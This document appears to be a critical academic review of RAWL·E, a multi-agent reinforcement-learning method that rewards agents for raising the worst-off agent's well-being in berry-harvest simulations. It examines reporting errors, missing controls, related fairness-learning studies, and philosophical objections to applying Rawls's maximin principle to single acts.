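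That seems right as a description, but a more general rule isn't necessarily fairer. "If high health, then throw" does not mention the neighbour. The more specific norm quoted earlier, in which a healthy agent throws when a neighbour's well-being is low, fits maximin better. The comparison is also uneven because the baseline's list for that harvest has no rules for high health. A behaviour becomes a norm only when all four agents share it, and the baseline agents may rarely have all been in high health with berries to spare.

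In the allotment harvest, the baseline norm for an agent with high health and a medium number of berries was to eat, whereas RAWL·E agents had norms of throwing berries in some of the same situations.

Woodgate's later summary of her research, *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), describes RAWL·E societies as having "more emerged cooperative norms". The merged lists do not support this for the capabilities harvest, where the baseline has four throwing rules and RAWL·E has two. However, merging shortens a list of general rules, so how often agents use the norms is better evidence of cooperation than how many norms there are.

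### Errors and missing details

An error in the paper's text greatly overstates how much RAWL·E improved social welfare in the allotment harvest. Woodgate and colleagues give the baseline's total well-being as 20.60, against 59.80 for RAWL·E, which would be nearly a threefold improvement. Their table gives the baseline as 51.50, which makes the improvement 16%, and only that figure fits the reported effect size (d = 0.64). They probably copied 20.60 from the wrong cell, since it is RAWL·E's total for berries eaten.

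The simulation parameters are a more serious problem because they conflict with both the reported well-being and the episode lengths. With the printed values, every agent's well-being would start at 500 and could not fall below 450, but the reported minimums lie between about 6 and 11. Health would never drop below 4.5, so the rule that an agent needs 0.6 health to throw would never apply.

Woodgate and colleagues also list the other values they tried, but these do not explain the discrepancy. Even with the lowest starting health listed, 5.0, and the fastest loss, 0.1 per step, an unfed agent would live for 50 steps. The runs must therefore have used a value that the paper does not list, or the simulation must have worked differently from its description. The deposited code should show which. Until someone checks it, the well-being scores are best read as relative, since the worst-off agent's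 gain of 3.64 in the allotment harvest may not mean 3.64 extra steps of life. The comparison between the societies can still hold if both ran under the same settings.

Woodgate and colleagues also don't report how many times they trained the agents. Reinforcement learning depends on chance, through the network's initial weights and the random actions an agent tries, so two training runs with identical settings can produce different policies. The 2,000 test episodes show how the trained agents cope with different starting positions, but not whether a second set of RAWL·E agents, trained from scratch, would share as much as the first. If they trained each society only once per harvest, each comparison is between a single pair of trained societies, however many episodes they ran.

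They report that RAWL·E agents did better than the baseline agents in every setup they tried, including societies of two agents, grids of other sizes, and 8 or 16 berries at the start. Testing these setups presumably meant training new agents, so the result probably does not depend on one lucky run. But they give no figures for these trials. They chose most of the network's settings, such as its size and learning rate, by "test performance", without saying whether that meant the performance of RAWL·E agents, baseline agents or both. Settings chosen to suit RAWL·E would have put the baseline agents at a disadvantage.

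## Is maximin responsible for the gains, and is this Rawls's maximin?

Woodgate and colleagues attribute their results to maximin, but their experiment changed several things at once. The only comparison society had no ethics module, and its agents earned different rewards for everyday actions.

### The missing comparisons

RAWL·E agents received less reward than baseline agents for eating and foraging but the same for throwing. Before any sanction, a throw was worth 50% as much as a meal to a baseline agent (0.5 / 1.0) and 62.5% as much to a RAWL·E agent (0.5 / 0.8). The penalty for a failed throw was also half as large for RAWL·E agents (0.1 against 0.2). To break even, an agent that has not yet learned when a throw will work needs 29% of its throws to succeed in the baseline society (0.2 / 0.7) but only 17% under RAWL·E (0.1 / 0.6). Some of the extra sharing may have come from these reward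 differences.

Lowering some rewards to offset the sanction was a reasonable precaution, but agents choose by comparing rewards. Also lowering the reward for throwing, to 0.4, would have kept the ratio at 50%.

Three more societies, all with RAWL·E's rewards, would separate the possible causes.

| Sanction | What a comparison with RAWL·E would show |
|---|---|
| None | Whether the sanction adds anything to the changed rewards |
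| ±0.4 for a change in total well-being | Whether it matters that the sanction concerns the worst off |
| ±0.4 for a change in inequality | Whether maximin does better than another principle that favours sharing |

A sanction on the total would be a demanding control because it gives no direct reason to share. Throwing a berry moves ten steps of life from one agent to another. In the earlier example, where A, B, C and D have 90, 40, 25 and 5 steps left, the total falls from 160 to 156 whether A throws its berry or eats it.

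### A partial test from PriENE

Woodgate and Ajmeri supplied part of this test in 2025, when they trained a separate society for each of several principles. Egoistic agents learn from the environment's rewards alone. Utilitarian agents also receive a sanction for changes in total well-being, maximin agents for changes in the lowest, and egalitarian agents for changes in the summed distance of every agent from the average. PriENE agents take the mean of the m sanctions:

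F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ) / m

The table applies this to the four agents above. It assumes that each sanction is worth 0.4, that well-being works as in RAWL·E and that everyone's health decays between comparisons.

| A's action | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the berry to D | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.13 |
| Throw the berry to C | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.13 |
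| Eat the berry | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.27 |

Maximin ranks feeding C, the second-poorest agent, the same as eating, while the mean ranks it between eating and feeding the poorest agent. Woodgate and Ajmeri note that other rules may suit other settings, such as issuing a penalty whenever any one principle does.

They tested the societies in a "colours harvest", where each agent can collect berries of only one colour and some colours are more plentiful. Agents can throw berries to one another across the grid. Each society played 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, with these average results:

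| Society | Minimum berries | Total berries | Maximum berries | Episode length | Gini of berries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 2.09 | 79.51 | 37.95 | 106.20 | 0.42 |
| Egoism | 2.06 | 69.12 | 35.48 | 95.08 | 0.43 |
| Egalitarian | 3.23 | 65.82 | 29.28 | 94.83 | 0.38 |
| Utilitarian | 1.96 | 77.14 | 42.90 | 100.55 | 0.48 |
| PriENE | 2.81 | 78.64 | 35.00 | 106.85 | 0.37 |

Compared with egoism, maximin raised the minimum by 0.03 berries (about 1%), the maximum by 2.47, and the total by 10.39. Nearly all the additional berries therefore went to agents other than the worst off. The egalitarian society had the highest minimum but the lowest total.

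This is poor support for the claim that a maximin sanction protects the worst off, though it does not refute it. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and report only averages, without spreads or significance tests, so the 0.03 may be noise. They do not list the environmental rewards in the paper, though their public code has the full parameters. The harvest also differs from those used for RAWL·E.

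They emphasize that PriENE did better than each principle on the measure that principle targets, with less inequality than egalitarianism, a higher minimum than maximin and a higher total than utilitarianism. This is true, but Woodgate's later summary, that PriENE societies are fairer and more sustainable than those with single principles, is too strong. The egalitarian society had a higher minimum than the PriENE society, and the maximin society had a higher total.

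### Why rewarding maximin may not raise the minimum

One explanation is that the sanction depends on the lowest well-being at each step, while the table counts berries over a whole episode. If different agents are worst off at different times, helping whoever is lowest could keep the society alive longer without raising the smallest final count. The maximin society did last longer than the egoistic one, which also helps explain its high total. Dividing average berries by average episode length gives 0.75 berries per step for the maximin society and 0.77 for the utilitarian one.

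The egalitarian sanction also rewards more kinds of help. It rewards A for feeding C as well as D, and for helping one of two agents tied for the minimum, which maximin does not reward. If C and D both have 5 steps left, A's throw to D reduces the summed distance from the average from 120 to 100, so A receives a reward. An agent that learns by trial and error may discover sharing sooner if more acts of sharing are rewarded. Woodgate and Ajmeri do not test this explanation.

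A fairness signal can even stop agents from producing anything to share. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents in Clean Up, a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. They penalized some agents for being ahead of or behind others. When the penalty for being ahead was strong and agents saw one another's true rewards, the agents stopped eating and harvested nothing. Mohamed and colleagues think this happened because an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner too.

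### Institutions and single acts

Even if maximin did cause the gains, RAWL·E's maximin differs from Rawls's in several ways. Rawls confined his principles to the basic structure of society, which an essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) describes as the constitution, an independent judiciary, legally recognized property, the economy and the family. Scholars disagree about how far this structure extends. Samuel Freeman, for instance, has argued that Rawls's principles should also shape private law. But even private law consists of general rules, such as contract law, that govern millions of transactions, whereas RAWL·E applies maximin to a single throw.

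Rawls also gave basic liberties priority over the difference principle. RAWL·E has no liberties to protect, and it weighs maximin against other rewards instead of giving it a fixed priority. An agent loses 0.4 for lowering the minimum but gains 0.8 from a meal, so doing both still leaves it with a net gain. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that changing rewards puts different objectives on "a single numerical scale" and so permits implicit trade-offs between them. They suggest both promoting ethical behaviour and explicitly preventing unethical outcomes.

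What counts as being badly off differs too. Rawls compared people's prospects over a whole life, measured in primary goods such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. RAWL·E compares steps left to live at one moment. It also follows a single individual, whereas *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out that Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefits of a group. If C and D form that group, their combined score rises from 30 to 38 when A feeds either of them, so both throws would earn a reward. (The same chapter shows that several plausible ways of defining the group nevertheless lead back to something close to leximin.)

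RAWL·E also differs from Rawls in the starting point it uses to measure gains. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls took equal division as the benchmark for fair cooperation, rather than people's present situation in an unjust society. RAWL·E measures gains from the previous step, however unequal it was. If the scores go from 90, 40, 25 and 5 to 200, 40, 25 and 6, every agent that compares the two sets of scores earns +0.4.

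G. A. Cohen gave the best philosophical reason for applying the principle to personal conduct anyway. Rawls permits inequalities that are needed to benefit the worst off, such as high pay that induces talented people to work harder. Cohen replied that the high pay is often necessary only because talented people refuse to work as hard for less, and they could hardly refuse if they sincerely accepted the difference principle. He concluded that a just society needs an egalitarian ethos that guides everyday choices, as well as just laws. Cohen could appeal to Rawls's own words, since Rawls linked the difference principle to fraternity. Kunz, in *Fraternity Difference Principle Correspondence*, notes that Rawls gave fraternity definite content as a requirement on institutions, where others had treated it as a sentiment.

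Rawls's defenders answer that institutions can secure justice in the background while people pursue their own ends. Andrew Williams added that citizens can check whether everyone obeys a tax law but not whether everyone is as generous as an ethos requires. His reply is weaker for software, because designers can inspect its rewards. A self-directed sanction is also closer to an ethos than a tax is, because no outside authority imposes it. But RAWL·E agents receive a reward of 0.5 from the environment for every throw, which looks more like the incentive payments that Cohen criticized. Cohen's argument also shows only that justice bears on personal choices, not that each choice should maximize the minimum.

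### Do fair parts make a fair whole?

Applying maximin to one decision at a time can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two committees each distribute food to Ana and Ben. The first can give Ana 10 and Ben 1, or give them 2 each. The second can give Ana 1 and Ben 10, or give them 2 each. Both committees follow maximin and choose equal shares, so Ana and Ben end up with 4 each. If both committees had chosen the unequal option, Ana and Ben would have had 11 each.

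Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, point out that two unfair distributions can cancel out and that two fair ones can add up to an unfair result. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, applies this general problem to Rawlsian algorithms. A reply, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), agrees that local use of the principle cannot ensure fairness across society, and suggests that taxing billionaires or a universal basic income might achieve more.

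The objection has limited force in the berry harvest, because every ethics module has information about the whole society and berries are the only good. But the module does treat each time step separately. If a plan lowers the minimum for two steps and then raises it by 20, the sanctions are −0.4, −0.4 and +0.4, which add up to a penalty even though the plan greatly improves the minimum.

The objection is serious outside the simulation. An agent that shares out one resource fairly may have no information about its users' wages, housing or health. Woodgate warns that focusing on algorithms alone can be too narrow and undermine actual fairness. She proposes that the people a system affects take part in its design.

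### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's reply

The economist John Harsanyi rejected maximin even for society as a whole. He agreed that a fair choice is one made in ignorance of one's own position, but argued that a rational person would assume an equal chance of being anyone. With n people whose utilities are u₁ to uₙ, that person would maximize the average:

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

If each unit of food adds one unit of utility, Harsanyi's rule favours distribution A from the earlier table (12, 9 and 3, an average of 8) over maximin's choice, C (9, 7 and 6, an average of 7.33). But food usually matters more to people who have little, so the rule doesn't have to neglect the hungry. If utility is the logarithm of food, the rule selects C, since 9 × 7 × 6 = 378 is more than 12 × 9 × 3 = 324.

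Harsanyi also argued that maximin gives absurd advice. Someone with a poor job in New York would have to refuse a much better one in Chicago, because the flight there might crash. In ethics, the principle would let a tiny benefit to the worst-off person outweigh enormous losses to everybody else.

Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle". He did not intend it for small-scale cases, such as how a doctor should treat patients, and thought that a society with just institutions would rarely face the extreme trade-offs in his critics' examples. Harsanyi found it strange that a basic moral principle should depend on scale. Whoever is right, RAWL·E cannot use Rawls's main defence against the counterexamples, because it applies maximin to four foragers.

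The choice behind the veil doesn't settle the matter either. Johan Gustafsson argues that people there would reject the difference principle. In *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) reply that he assumes in his models that what is rational for one person is also rational for a group, and that this begs the question in favour of utilitarianism.

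Rejecting maximin also has a drawback. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) shows that we must accept maximin, including the enormous losses that Harsanyi complained of, if we believe that trifling gains to well-off people can never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off, however many people gain.

### Agents that cannot see everyone's well-being

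RAWL·E agents observe everyone's exact well-being, which few real systems would allow. Woodgate and Ajmeri leave inferring well-being from local information to future work.

Mohamed and colleagues offer a possible way to estimate another agent's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards from experience, then applies that model to what it sees another agent do to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. In Clean Up with five agents, the most productive society, whose agents saw true rewards, collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest member earned nothing. A society that combined estimated rewards, an aversion to inequality and a forecast of future earnings collected about 12% fewer apples but divided them and the cleaning almost equally.

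The method only partly applies to RAWL·E. Mohamed and colleagues tested a dislike of inequality and concern for others' average outcome, neither of which is maximin. During training, each of their agents still had access to everything the others saw and did. When each agent could see only a 15-by-15 window of the map, the performance of the combination that had shared so well collapsed, because the forecasts were wrong about agents outside the observer's view. Concern for others' average outcome still worked when it was added to the learning update instead of the reward, but RAWL·E puts its sanction in the reward.

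More information is not always better, either. *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, cites work in which agents that could identify members of their own tribe cooperated with them and defected against outsiders.

### People who reject maximin

Woodgate accepts that building a single moral doctrine into AI may impose it on people who reasonably reject it. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) instead start from the values of a system's members and propose measuring how far the system's norms conflict with them. A persistent conflict would prompt the organization to revise its norms or members to reflect on their values. For example, a vaccination rule may conflict with some members' convictions, or remain in force after the pandemic that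 justified it has ended.

This is a research agenda without experiments. It also raises again the is–ought problem that led Woodgate and colleagues to Rawls. If the slow foragers in the earlier field have come to accept that they should give way, norms and values agree and the system is in equilibrium, though some still go hungry. Ajmeri and colleagues partly answer this by proposing measures that would account for minority values, saying that the procedure for revising norms should be fair, and allowing that some disobedience may be desirable. A principle such as maximin could be another check on the norms that members accept.

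### Learners that optimize the minimum directly

Woodgate and colleagues want to try their method in more realistic settings and with other learning algorithms. Newer systems are also mostly tested in small games, but some maximize the worst-off agent's outcome more directly.

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) leaves the agents selfish and adds a mediator that decides who leads at each stage. The mediator tries to maximize the lowest expected return over the whole game. In one task, a leader can collect a resource worth 5 to itself and 1 to its follower, or one worth 4 to each. A simple mediator that picked the leader who looked fairest at each stage gave leaders no reason to change, and results varied widely. The full version tracks past earnings, rewards fair leaders with more turns as leader, and can transfer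 rewards at the end. Across five training runs, it achieved a higher minimum return than the simple mediator in the harder tasks. RAWL·E's sanction does not track who has already gained.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) changes only the objective and keeps the rest of the system fixed, a comparison that RAWL·E lacks. One language model wrote a program to control ten agents in a version of Clean Up. A second, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly revised the first model's instructions and tools to maximize either the agents' total return or their minimum return.

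| Model writing the program | Objective | Total return per step | Return of the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Minimum | 3.16 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimum | 2.57 | 179 |

All four runs that optimized for the minimum produced an explicit fairness mechanism, usually taking turns at cleaning, and none of the four that optimized for the total did. Here we can credit the gain for the worst off to maximin with some confidence, even with only two runs per row. But a single program with a full view of the game controlled every agent, which avoids the problem of getting separate learners to cooperate.

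Maximin's results still depended on the method. When Gallego let an optimizer change only the prompt, one of two Sonnet runs ended with every agent cleaning and none eating, so all had the same loss. In Gathering, a game where all agents bear the same burdens, maximizing the total return was enough for nearly equal returns. Whether maximin adds anything therefore depends on the game. Testing this for the berry harvests would require a society whose sanction is based on the total.
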